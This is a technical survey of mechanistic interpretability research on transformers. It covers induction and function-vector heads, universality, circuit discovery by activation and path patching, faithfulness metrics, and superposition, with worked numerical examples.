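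Induction heads seem to form in every ordinary transformer with more than one layer. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports strong ones in all eight small open models it examined, with scores for attending to the right token between 0.869 and 0.978, compared with about 0.011 for a random head. But different circuits can produce this behaviour. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a second mechanism, in which an earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and retrieves its position. The induction head then attends to the position after that one. This mechanism changes the head's query, whereas the circuit in the two-layer model changes its keys. Induction heads therefore support universality of function, but they would fail the *Zoom In* test, which requires the same weight structure.

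Olsson and colleagues also proposed that induction heads might provide most of the in-context learning in large transformers. They used the term to mean that a model's predictions improve as it processes more of a text. They scored it by subtracting the loss on the 50th token from the loss on the 500th, averaged over many texts. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual token, measured in nats. If the loss falls from 3.0 on the 50th token to 2.6 on the 500th, the improvement is 0.4 nats, and the model gives the correct token about e^0.4 ≈ 1.5 times as much probability at the later position.

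In-context learning appeared abruptly. It improved predictions by less than 0.15 nats before a window between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and by about 0.4 nats for the rest of training. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the training loss showed a small bump. The ordinary one-layer models developed no induction heads and little in-context learning. Predictions also changed as copying would suggest. In the opening of a Harry Potter book, the models got better at completing "Dursleys", which appears several times, and worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

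*Language Models "Grok" to Copy* (2024) reports that three models trained with different batch sizes all learned to copy from context after around 38,000 updates. They had seen different amounts of text by then, so the window in which models learn to copy is not a fixed number of tokens.

To test whether induction heads caused the improvement, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that these heads would be easier to form. In their "smeared key" models, each head mixes the key at one position with the key at the position before:

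new key_j = s × key_j + (1 − s) × key_(j−1),

where the head learns the share s. In the sequence A B C A with s = 0.5, half of the key at B comes from the preceding A, so a query that looks for A can find a match there without help from an earlier layer. One-layer models with this change developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that ablating a head in a finished model shows only that the behaviour depends on the head at that checkpoint, not that the ability developed because the head formed. A change made before training provides evidence for the second claim. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* reports a similar link in a much simpler setting, where the model can be described with 19 numbers. Three of them grew large during training. Together they form an induction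 head, and their growth drove the fall in loss. Training only those three gave much the same result, slightly faster.

### Why the evidence was weaker for large models

Olsson and colleagues ablated attention heads more than 50,000 times, all in small models. In the models without MLPs, almost all of the in-context learning came from induction heads. In small models with MLPs, removing these heads also reduced in-context learning, but the researchers considered this only suggestive evidence that the heads were the main cause, because attention and MLP layers can produce in-context learning together. They had no ablations for their full-scale models and at most 15 training snapshots of each, so they described their evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models as correlational.

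The timing has another possible explanation. During this window, a model might first learn to combine heads in different layers, which would allow induction heads and other mechanisms to form together. Larger models have more heads that could form these other mechanisms.

The score itself was also a reason for doubt, because it was about 0.4 nats for both a two-layer model and the 13-billion-parameter one. It must therefore miss much of what people mean by in-context learning. Large models still predicted better at every position, but they gained most of that advantage within the first ten tokens, before the range the score measures.

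The group found heads in its largest model that passed the copying test and also did something more abstract. One attended to the matching words in English, French and German versions of a sentence. Another worked on lines such as "April frog: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number depends on whether the line pairs a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. It gave about 65 per cent of its attention to earlier lines of the same type. These examples show that one head can both copy text and match more abstract patterns, but not how much of a large model's in-context learning depends on such heads.

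### Repeating a sequence and learning a task

In-context learning more commonly means learning a task from a few examples in the prompt. After "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", the right continuation is "Cairo". A head that copies text can't produce this answer, because the word isn't in the prompt.

Some heads instead carry a summary of the task, called a function vector. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) gives an example in which researchers add together the outputs of a few heads on prompts such as "hot: cold, fast: slow". When they insert the sum into the model's residual stream on the prompt "good:", which contains no examples, the model answers "bad".

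Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples so that the examples no longer showed the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average on intact prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

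The top 2 per cent of heads by each measure hardly overlapped, and in seven of the models they did not overlap at all. Still, function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile as induction heads, and the reverse was also true. Ablating the strongest induction heads can therefore remove some of the function-vector mechanism by accident. Yin and Steinhardt avoided this by sparing the top 2 per cent of the other kind in each ablation:

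| Heads removed | Accuracy on tasks learned from examples | Improvement from the 50th to the 500th token |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | Little effect; about the same as removing random heads in models above 1 billion parameters | Larger effect in models above 345 million parameters |
| Function-vector heads | Large loss | Smaller effect, though the gap narrows with size |

This helps explain why earlier work reached a different conclusion. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Crosbie and Shutova, in which ablating the top induction heads significantly reduced performance on language and pattern-recognition tasks. Yin and Steinhardt found the same effect until they excluded the function-vector heads from the ablation.

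In Yin and Steinhardt's smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally for learning tasks. They take the change with size as evidence against strong universality. The change also means that researchers studying a small model can identify a real mechanism but misjudge its importance in a large one. Importance also varies among small models. *Reading Without a Reader* reports that removing the single best induction head significantly reduced copying in three models from the OPT and Pythia families, but had weak or non-significant effects in the GPT-2 family.

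A group of heads can also matter more than its ablation suggests. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, studied candidate function-vector heads in three Pythia models that had to infer a labelling rule from four examples. Some heads supported the correct label and others suppressed it. Removing the suppressors raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. In one case, removing the supporters lowered the log-probability advantage of the correct label by 0.25 nats, removing the suppressors raised it by 0.29, and removing both changed almost nothing. So the small effect of ablating induction heads does not prove that each of them is irrelevant to learning tasks. One group that suppressed correct labels supported correct answers on an antonym task, so it is risky to assign a head one fixed role even within a single model.

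Longer context may also help in ways that have little to do with copying or few-shot tasks. In a short note from September 2025, Anthropic compared the features active in a model on English and French versions of the same paragraphs. The two versions shared a larger proportion of their active features in the last sentence than in the first. Unrelated paragraphs shared a smaller proportion in the last sentence than in the first, so the increase did not come simply from features that fire late in any text. Anthropic interprets the increase as the model building a richer representation of the meaning as it processes more of the text. The result is preliminary and doesn't identify the heads involved, but it suggests another reason why later tokens might be easier to predict.

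### Training a model to copy less

Yin and Steinhardt also followed the heads through the training of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads started with high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. No head changed in the other direction. They speculated that learning induction helps models learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. They also considered that these heads might have several functions at once, but this fits poorly with the damage caused by removing function-vector heads with low induction scores.

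Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested how important copying is by changing how a model was trained. They trained one model with 1 billion parameters in the usual way, and another whose loss left out tokens an induction head could predict, meaning any token that completed a pair seen earlier in the text. In "the cat sat near the cat", for example, the second "cat" is left out because "the cat" has already occurred. This removed 31.7 per cent of the training tokens from the loss.

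The second model, which was discouraged from copying, was much worse at repeating random sequences, with accuracy 66 per cent below that of the ordinary model. Only one of its 128 heads ever scored above 80 per cent on attending to the right token, compared with 12 in the ordinary model, and the abrupt change during training disappeared. To check whether less training was the cause, the group also trained a third model, leaving out the same number of tokens at random. After 5,000 steps, the third model repeated random sequences with 93.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 93.7 per cent for the ordinary model and 13.3 per cent for the one discouraged from copying.

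Yet the model that was poor at copying learned tasks from examples about as well as the ordinary one. On 34 tasks whose answers normally have to be generated, not copied, it averaged 19.5 per cent and the ordinary model 20.6 per cent. Without the prompts that happened to contain the right answer in another example, it scored 22.1 per cent and the ordinary model 15.1 per cent, so copying had inflated the ordinary model's result. Function-vector heads still developed in the weaker copier and still mattered.

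Şahin and colleagues also recalculated the improvement between the 50th and 500th tokens using only tokens that copying could not predict. On this measure, even the ordinary model showed no sudden jump. The abrupt change that Olsson and colleagues found therefore seems to be mainly the model learning to copy, which affects the overall loss visibly because ordinary text is repetitive.

This is strong evidence that few-shot learning doesn't require the abrupt change. Induction may still play some role, because the altered training weakened induction heads without eliminating them. The main comparison used only one random seed, and accuracy on many tasks was low, but a run with 2.8 billion parameters and two extra seeds showed similar trends.

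*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) found the same division of labour between function-vector heads and induction heads in models with 3 billion parameters. It compared an ordinary 36-layer model with a "grown" model, which started with four layers and reached 36 by repeatedly duplicating some of them, and a "looped" model, which runs one block of layers twice. All three were trained on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order. In each, removing function-vector heads did more damage to learning from examples, while removing induction heads did more damage to the improvement in prediction late in a text.

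But the grown and looped models relied more on induction heads for both. Kapl and colleagues traced the twelve strongest induction heads in the grown model back to four heads in the original four-layer network, and ten of the twelve came from two of those four. The three models thus showed weak universality, in that the same kinds of head appeared in all of them but their number, location and importance depended on how each model was built.

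### Neurons and features in separately trained models

Other work compares models that differ only in their random seed, where strong universality should be easiest to find. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, ran five such models on 100 million tokens and calculated the correlation between every pair of neurons across models. Only 1 to 5 per cent of neurons had a counterpart that consistently fired on the same inputs. Most of these had clear interpretations and fell into a few families. Some switch off attention heads, some make the model more or less certain about the next token, and some raise or lower the chance that that token belongs to a particular set.

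*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) tracks universal neurons through the training of five GPT-2 models. They appear early and become more common, especially in deeper layers, and over 80 per cent remain universal at later checkpoints. Removing them significantly raises the loss.

These results support strong universality for a small minority of neurons. Olah and colleagues considered correlational evidence insufficient, but the patterns that Gurnee and colleagues found in the neurons' weights strengthen the case. The lack of matches for the other 95 per cent or more of neurons is weaker evidence against universality than it seems, because if features are directions, two models could represent the same feature using different combinations of neurons, and no single pair would match.

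Comparing features directly would be better, but the comparison depends on the method used to extract them. Sparse autoencoders can learn different lists of features from the same data, according to work cited in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). Similar functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features, according to the paper's subtitle. Another study it cites describes individual features as unstable but the subspaces they occupy as reproducible. If two models yield different lists, the difference may therefore come from the autoencoders. *SharedSAE* (2026) proposes a single list for several language models, which would make their features easier to compare. But using a shared list is itself a choice about how to describe the models, and models with similar features may still connect them with different weights. This work does not yet establish either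 form of universality.

### High and low frequencies in the mouse brain

Olah and colleagues suggested an even harder test of universality, in which biologists look in brains for a previously unknown feature first found in an artificial network. Finding one would be extremely strong evidence for universality. Some neuroscientists had told them that high-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine detail on one side and smoothness on the other, might be a candidate.

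In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) found mouse neurons with a similar preference. They recorded thousands of neurons in the primary visual cortex while showing the animals 5,100 natural images, then trained an artificial network to predict each neuron's response. They used the network to generate 20 images per neuron that looked as different from each other as possible but should each produce at least 85 per cent of the neuron's strongest predicted response. They then showed these images to the same mice. Across 500 neurons from eight animals, the images produced on average 75 per cent of the response to the neuron's single best image.

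For many neurons, the images divided the visible patch into two parts. One contained a finely detailed texture, which could shift without weakening the response, and the other contained a fixed pattern of lower frequency. In natural images that strongly excited these neurons, the border between the two parts lined up with the edges of objects. InceptionV1 also uses its high-low frequency detectors to find object boundaries.

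The match is striking but incomplete, because the mouse neurons need a particular pattern in the low-frequency part, whereas the low-frequency inputs in InceptionV1 respond to smooth or coarse texture more generally. The images also came from an artificial network, so they might favour features that such networks represent easily, although testing them on live neurons reduces this concern.

Ding and colleagues also analysed a map of connections between neurons in the mouse cortex. Neurons tended to tolerate more variation in an image than the neurons that supplied their input. This general hierarchy does not show that the mouse brain builds its detectors from separate high-frequency and low-frequency parts, as InceptionV1 does. The mouse results therefore support weak universality, since two very different systems have similar features for finding boundaries, but they do not yet show a shared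 circuit.

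## Finding circuits by intervention and testing them

Multiplying out weights stops being practical once a transformer has MLP layers, so Olsson and colleagues had to identify induction heads in large models by their behaviour. A second way of finding circuits starts from a behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name. Researchers change activations inside the model and see how this affects the output.

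In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) describe the usual workflow in three steps. Researchers first choose a behaviour, a set of prompts that elicit it and a number that measures it. They then decide what to treat as a unit, such as a whole attention head or a single neuron. Finally, they intervene on the units and the connections between them, and discard those that have little effect on the measured behaviour.

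### Activation patching and path patching

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of a model with the corresponding activation from a run on another input. The earlier prompt, "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", should continue with "Mary". If the second sentence starts with "Mary" instead, the answer is "John". A convenient measure is the logit difference, which here is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

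1. Run the model on the original prompt and save its activations. The logit difference is 3.0.
2. Run it on the altered prompt. The logit difference is −3.0.
3. Run the altered prompt again, but replace one head's output with the output saved in step 1. The logit difference is now 1.5.

The head restores 4.5 of the 6.0 that separate the two prompts:

(1.5 − (−3.0)) / (3.0 − (−3.0)) = 4.5 / 6.0 = 75%.

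The altered prompt determines what the experiment can find. Both prompts call for a name, so a head that only signals "a name comes next" gives the same output in both runs, and patching it changes nothing. The percentages for different heads need not add up to 100, because two heads in a chain can each restore the same 75 per cent.

Patching in the opposite direction, from the altered prompt into the original run, tests whether the head is necessary. The two directions can give different results, for example when either of two heads is enough to produce the answer. Restoring one head then recovers the answer completely, but corrupting only one has no effect.

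Patching a head affects every later component that reads its output. Path patching isolates the effect of one component, the sender, on another, the receiver:

1. Save the activations on both prompts.
2. Run the original prompt with every head fixed at its original output, except the sender, which gets its output from the altered prompt. Record the input that the receiver would now get.
3. Run the original prompt once more, giving the receiver the recorded input and letting everything after it respond normally.

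Suppose a sender outputs 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the altered one. A middle head doubles the sender's output, and the receiver adds both outputs, so it normally gets 1 + 2 = 3. Ordinary patching sets the sender to 0, so the middle head also outputs 0 and the receiver gets 0. Path patching sets the sender to 0 but holds the middle head at 2, so the receiver gets 2. The direct path therefore supplies 1 of the 3.

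### The indirect-object circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced path patching to explain how GPT-2 small completes sentences like the one about John and Mary, a task they called indirect object identification. They generated prompts from 15 templates and 100 first names, and made altered versions with three unrelated names, which leave no correct answer. Over 100,000 prompts, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time. The logit difference averaged 3.56, which corresponds to making "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John".

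The group worked backwards from the output and found 26 heads, out of 144, in seven classes:

| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | Record at "and" that "John" came before it |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first |
| Induction | 4 | At the second "John", attend to the word after the first |
| S-inhibition | 4 | At the final "to", attend to the second "John" and steer the name movers away from the first |
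| Name mover | 3 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Help to supply the answer when the name movers are missing |

Wang and colleagues identified the name movers first, because patching their direct paths to the logits caused the largest drops. To check that these heads copy names in general, the researchers took the residual stream at a name's position, multiplied it by a head's OV matrix and converted the result to logits. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. The negative name movers passed the same test with the sign reversed. Wang and colleagues speculated that these negative heads make the model less confident, which would limit its loss when it is wrong.

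Path patching into the name movers' queries then revealed the S-inhibition heads ("S" stands for the subject, John). These heads pass on two signals, the repeated name itself and the position where it first occurred. The group separated the signals by patching in outputs from prompts that reversed one or both of them, and found that the results roughly fit

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position signal + 0.99 × name signal,

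where each signal is 1 when correct and −1 when reversed. Reversing both predicts −3.30, and the measured value was −3.16. Position therefore matters more, and the heads mostly communicate by pointing to a word instead of copying it.

The position signal comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. This use of induction heads was unexpected, since they would normally predict "and" after the second "John". Wang and colleagues did not work out how these heads produce the signal.

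Surprisingly, when the group removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. Backup heads, which had contributed little before, now wrote the answer, and the negative name movers became less negative. Of the eight heads classed as backups, four closely resemble name movers, while one mostly copies the wrong name. The group suggested that the model had learned to tolerate missing heads because it was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network.

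### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit against three criteria. Let F be the average logit difference, M the whole model and C the circuit. They ran C by replacing the output of each head outside it with that head's average output over the altered prompts.

A faithful circuit has a score, F(C), close to the full model's score, F(M). The gap was 0.46 against a model score of 3.56, so the circuit achieved 87 per cent of the model's performance.

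Completeness requires the circuit C and the model M to stay similar when both lose the same heads. For every set K of heads in the circuit, |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits, and either alone gives a logit difference of 3. An explanation that lists only the first is perfectly faithful, but removing that circuit leaves the explanation with 0 and the model with 3, which exposes the omission. The 26-head circuit did well when K was a random set or a whole class of heads. It failed on the worst sets found by a search, where the gap reached 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original logit difference.

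Minimality requires every head to matter in some situation. For each head, the group looked for a set K of other heads such that removing the head together with K gave a clearly different result than removing K alone. Every head passed, but some changed the logit difference by only about 1 per cent of its original value.

A simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the backup and negative name movers, came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference. It would have been the better explanation if judged only on faithfulness, but it was easier to prove incomplete.

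The study also left the MLP layers in place without explaining what they did. Removing any one of them except the first did little damage, but the model could no longer do the task when all the later ones were removed together. Wang and colleagues used the circuit to predict where the model would fail. If the model relies on detecting repeated names, an extra sentence that repeats the correct name, such as "Mary had a good day", should confuse it. With such a sentence added, the model preferred the wrong name 23 per cent of the time, compared with 0.4 per cent when the extra sentence repeated "John". Wang and colleagues conceded that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

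### Automating the search

A study like this takes a lot of manual work. Conmy and colleagues automated the patching step with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which starts at the output and works back through the model, testing each connection. It replaces the connection's value with the value from an altered prompt, then measures the KL divergence between the resulting output probabilities and those of the full model. The KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical. If the replacement raises the divergence by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC permanently deletes the connection.

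With a threshold of 0.01, for example, ACDC deletes a connection whose removal raises the divergence from 0.020 to 0.024, and keeps one whose removal would raise it from 0.024 to 0.060. The threshold applies to each deletion separately, so small increases can add up.

One test of the ACDC algorithm used prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", after which GPT-2 small assigns higher probability to numbers above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 connections. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, and these connections covered all five types of component in the known circuit. But the results depended heavily on the choice of altered prompts, and the algorithm failed at some settings.

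ACDC needs a separate run of the model for every connection it tests. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced these runs with an estimate based on gradients. If a connection carries the value e and L is the measure of behaviour, then

effect of patching ≈ (e on altered prompt − e on original prompt) · ∂L/∂e.

Edge attribution patching estimates the effect of every connection at once, using two forward passes and one backward pass. It keeps the connections with the largest estimated effects.

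The estimate assumes that L changes linearly with e. Suppose that L = 4e − e², and that e is 0 on the original prompt and 2 on the altered one. The gradient at 0 is 4, so the estimated effect is 2 × 4 = 8, but the true effect is 4. The average gradient between 0 and 2 is 2, which gives the correct effect, 2 × 2 = 4. A later variant uses integrated gradients to approximate this average with a few extra passes.

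In a small model that completes Python documentation, the estimates correlated only weakly with the true patching effects (R² = 0.27) and were about twice as large. Yet across three tasks, the method recovered human-found circuits better than ACDC overall. Syed and colleagues recommend using it to prune the network first, then running ACDC on what remains. They also note that human-found circuits are an imperfect standard and that a new task has no such circuit for comparison.

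Automation makes it possible to search larger models, but it doesn't explain what each component does, and working that out took up much of the indirect-object study.

### Benchmark scores

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark so that researchers could compare search methods on the same tasks and models. It defines faithfulness as

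f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where m is a logit difference, C the circuit, N the full model and ∅ the model with everything ablated. If the full model scores 3, the ablated model −3 and the circuit 2.4, then f = 5.4/6 = 0.9. The benchmark calculates f for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1 to 100 per cent of the connections, and takes the area between the resulting curve and 1. A score of 0 is perfect:

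| Method | Indirect objects, GPT-2 small | Indirect objects, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Indirect objects, Llama-3.1 8B | Harder science questions, Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run | not run |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| The same with integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
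| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.69 |

Choosing whole components does badly because each one brings all its outgoing connections with it. Exact patching did worse than its approximation on Qwen. Mueller and colleagues suggest this is because exact patching ran so slowly that they had to use fewer examples, and because the effect of removing one connection may not predict the effect of removing many. In a competition on the benchmark, combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects worked particularly well, according to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025).

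Mueller and colleagues conclude that the field has made real progress. The gap between these scores and random choice supports that conclusion for locating the parts that drive a behaviour. But they also tested the methods on a small model trained to contain a known circuit, where they could check the chosen connections directly. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the edge attribution methods scored 0.71 to 0.81, compared with 0.44 for random choice. A method can therefore find faithful circuits and still choose some wrong connections.

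### Testing an explanation as a whole

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* describes a stricter test, which showed that the simple account of induction heads was incomplete. The test simultaneously replaces all the activations that an explanation treats as irrelevant, so it checks what the explanation leaves out as well as what it includes.

The simple account's score of 35 per cent did not surprise the researchers, and some of those behind the earlier work on induction heads had guessed roughly this figure. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* also tested a more specific alternative to the version that recovered 91 per cent. First-layer heads read only embeddings, so the three that attend to copies of the current token should have the same effect as if they attended to the token itself. Treating the three heads this way when forming the queries recovered 86 per cent. The low first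 score led to a better account of the mechanism.

### How the ablation changes the score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same ablation method. Researchers can remove components or connections, at all positions or only some, and replace them with zeros, averages or values from another prompt. When Miller and colleagues varied these choices for the indirect-object circuit, its faithfulness score, originally 87 per cent, rose above 100 per cent in some cases and fell below zero in others. Removing connections at specific positions, the method that best matches the circuit as Wang and colleagues described it, gave a median score well above 100 per cent.

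The score also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after the division. Suppose that the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. The ratio of the averages is 2/2.5 = 80 per cent, but the average of the ratios is (50 + 200)/2 = 125 per cent. Scores also varied widely between prompts, so a circuit can have a good average score and still behave unlike the model on many prompts.

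Miller and colleagues argue that the ablation partly defines the task, not that the scores are meaningless. Substituting zeros removes the information that a name should come next, so the circuit has to include the parts that work this out. Substituting averages over similar prompts leaves that information in place, so the circuit only has to choose between names. In two tiny models with known programs, three automated methods had seemed to fail because researchers had defined the correct circuit using one kind of ablation and searched with another. Once the ablations matched, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly. This answers part of the objection, provided that researchers state which task their ablation defines.

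### Several circuits for one behaviour

Using the same method doesn't guarantee a single answer. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly, and each had, on average, about 536 ways to assign logic gates to its neurons.

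The network has only 18 connections between neurons, so many of the 85 circuits must overlap. The range of interpretations is a more serious problem. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", and both algorithms matched the network's internal states perfectly under intervention. Larger networks had more explanations, while networks that learned several tasks at once had fewer, at least up to four tasks. Language models are much larger but also learn many more tasks, so we can't tell from these trends whether they would have more or fewer explanations.

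Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2. They searched for a circuit that could do the indirect-object task with everything outside it set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's connections. Both circuits were 100 per cent accurate. They had 1,158 and 1,289 connections but shared only 96, or 4.1 per cent of the 2,351 distinct connections. Other tasks gave similar results. Established methods were unstable too. ACDC's circuit changed with the order in which it visited the heads, and edge attribution patching selected different connections when only the names in the prompts changed.

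Chen and colleagues conclude that no circuit is *the* mechanism for a task, and that the circuits do not converge on a common core. Their own results are partial evidence against the second claim. The circuits from twenty searches with the penalty shared 11 connections, whereas twenty random sets of the same size would almost certainly share none. Those 11 connections alone were over 90 per cent accurate, and just three of them reached 86.7 per cent. But they point out that removing any one of the three from the full model had little effect. When they split the prompts by the order of the names, they also found good circuits for each half that used none of the three.

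The three connections run from the input through the first MLP layer to the values of one head, and from there to the output. Wang and colleagues had classified this head as a negative name mover. If its queries and keys receive no information from the text, it should attend equally to every position, and so lower the score for "John" twice and for "Mary" once. That would put "Mary" ahead without any of the S-inhibition heads. If this is the explanation, the circuit shows one way the model's parts can solve the task, but the intact model may solve it differently. Removing any two of the three connections from the full model cut accuracy to about 31 per cent, which suggests that they matter there too. But a simple chain can't explain this result, because removing one connection should be enough to break it.

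Defenders of circuit discovery have several replies:

- A stricter target narrows the choice. Chen and colleagues tried another search method that can preserve either the right answer or the model's whole output distribution. For indirect objects, the least similar pair of circuits shared 6 per cent of their connections in the first case and 34 per cent in the second.
- Some of the variety may lie in the prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) argues that averaging over many prompts can merge different mechanisms into one circuit, and groups the prompts first. In one arithmetic test on Llama-3.1 8B, a circuit found on sums with three numbers also handled two, but not the reverse.
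- An explanation can be useful without being unique. Méloux and colleagues discuss this pragmatic view, on which it is enough that an explanation predicts the model's behaviour or helps to control it. Chen and colleagues likewise consider the circuits they found meaningful and causally relevant.

The first two replies only partly solve the problem, since 34 per cent is still far from agreement. The third is reasonable for someone who wants to edit a behaviour, but accepting it means giving up the claim to have found the algorithm the model uses.

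### Two meanings of "circuit"

That claim was central to the original programme, in which circuits connected features. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that their definition, based on model components, was coarser. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) notes that some later work extended the term "circuit" to general flows of information through a model.

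The two kinds of circuit support different conclusions. An algorithm read from the weights should hold for any input that activates the features involved, and it can be used to predict the effect of editing a weight. A subgraph found by intervention is sufficient for one task, on chosen prompts and under a chosen ablation. It may do something else on other text, and finding it doesn't necessarily explain how the model does the task. But intervention works in models whose weights nobody can yet interpret, and it measures effects on the output directly, whereas a large weight doesn't guarantee such an effect.

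The indirect-object study falls between the two, because Wang and colleagues also examined what the heads attend to and copy. Even so, a head or an MLP layer is a large unit that may do several jobs. For example, listing the induction heads in their circuit as nodes would not have revealed that later heads were using them as pointers.

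## Superposition: why one neuron may respond to unrelated things

A unit that responds to several unrelated things complicates the analysis of any kind of circuit, and the *Distill* group encountered this problem early. The best-known example is 4e:55, an InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues rejected the idea that it detects something cats and cars have in common, because feature visualization produced a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no obvious shared element.

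This is why Zoom In classes the neuron as polysemantic. A neuron would not qualify if it responded only to the same kind of thing in different forms, as the dog-head neuron does when it responds to dog heads facing either left or right.

Polysemantic neurons make weights ambiguous. Suppose a weight of 2 connects a neuron that responds to cats and cars with a later neuron that responds to kittens and lorries. A positive weight makes sense between cats and kittens, and between cars and lorries. But the same weight also connects cats to lorries and cars to kittens, and a researcher can't tell from the weight which of the four connections the network uses. If each neuron has five meanings, one weight stands for 25 connections. Olah and colleagues hoped either to "unfold" a network into neurons with one meaning each, or to train networks without polysemantic neurons.

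### The car detector and the dog neurons

Zoom In based its explanation of polysemantic neurons on a single circuit. A neuron in module 4c of InceptionV1 detects cars from windows at the top of its image patch and wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, its signal spreads over a number of neurons that seem mainly to detect other things, particularly dogs, rather than going to another car detector.

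The group thought this mixing was, in a sense, deliberate, because the network had already separated cars from dogs before mixing them again. Olah and colleagues named the phenomenon superposition and suggested that it lets a network represent more features than it has neurons. Cars and dogs rarely appear in the same photograph, so a later layer could still distinguish them.

In an invented example, four neurons each detect a different breed of dog. A dog activates one of them at 1, and a car activates all four at 0.5. A later neuron that adds up the four activations and has a bias of −1 outputs max(0, 1 − 1) = 0 for a dog and max(0, 2 − 1) = 1 for a car. The four neurons therefore represent five features, and the later neuron can detect the fifth, the car. But it also wrongly outputs 1 when two breeds appear together, because their activations also add up to 2.

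An n-dimensional space has room for only n directions at exact right angles to one another, but the number of directions that can be almost at right angles grows exponentially with n.

### Two features in one dimension

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested the idea on networks small enough to analyse completely. The input x is a list of features, each of which is usually zero. The network has to squeeze them through a layer with fewer dimensions than there are features, then reconstruct them:

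x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

The matrix W compresses the features, its transpose Wᵀ expands them, and the bias b and the ReLU clean up the result. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x′, giving more weight to the features designated as important.

The smallest interesting case has two features and one dimension. Let W = (1, −1) and b = 0, so that the network stores the single number x₁ − x₂ and reads the first feature from positive values and the second from negative ones:

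| Features present | Stored number | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| First only | 1 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Second only | −1 | (0, 1) | 0 |
| Both | 0 | (0, 0) | 2 |

If each feature independently equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, both are present with probability p², and the expected error from sharing is 2p². Setting W to (1, 0) instead stores the first feature perfectly and drops the second. This gives an error of 1 whenever the second feature is present, so the expected error is p. At p = 0.05, the expected error is 0.005 with sharing and 0.05, ten times as much, with one feature dropped. Sharing has the lower expected error whenever p is below 0.5.

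The boundary moves if the network also has adjustable biases. It can then always output p for the dropped feature, which reduces the loss to p(1 − p). With the best bias for each arrangement, sharing gives a lower loss when p is below about 0.38.

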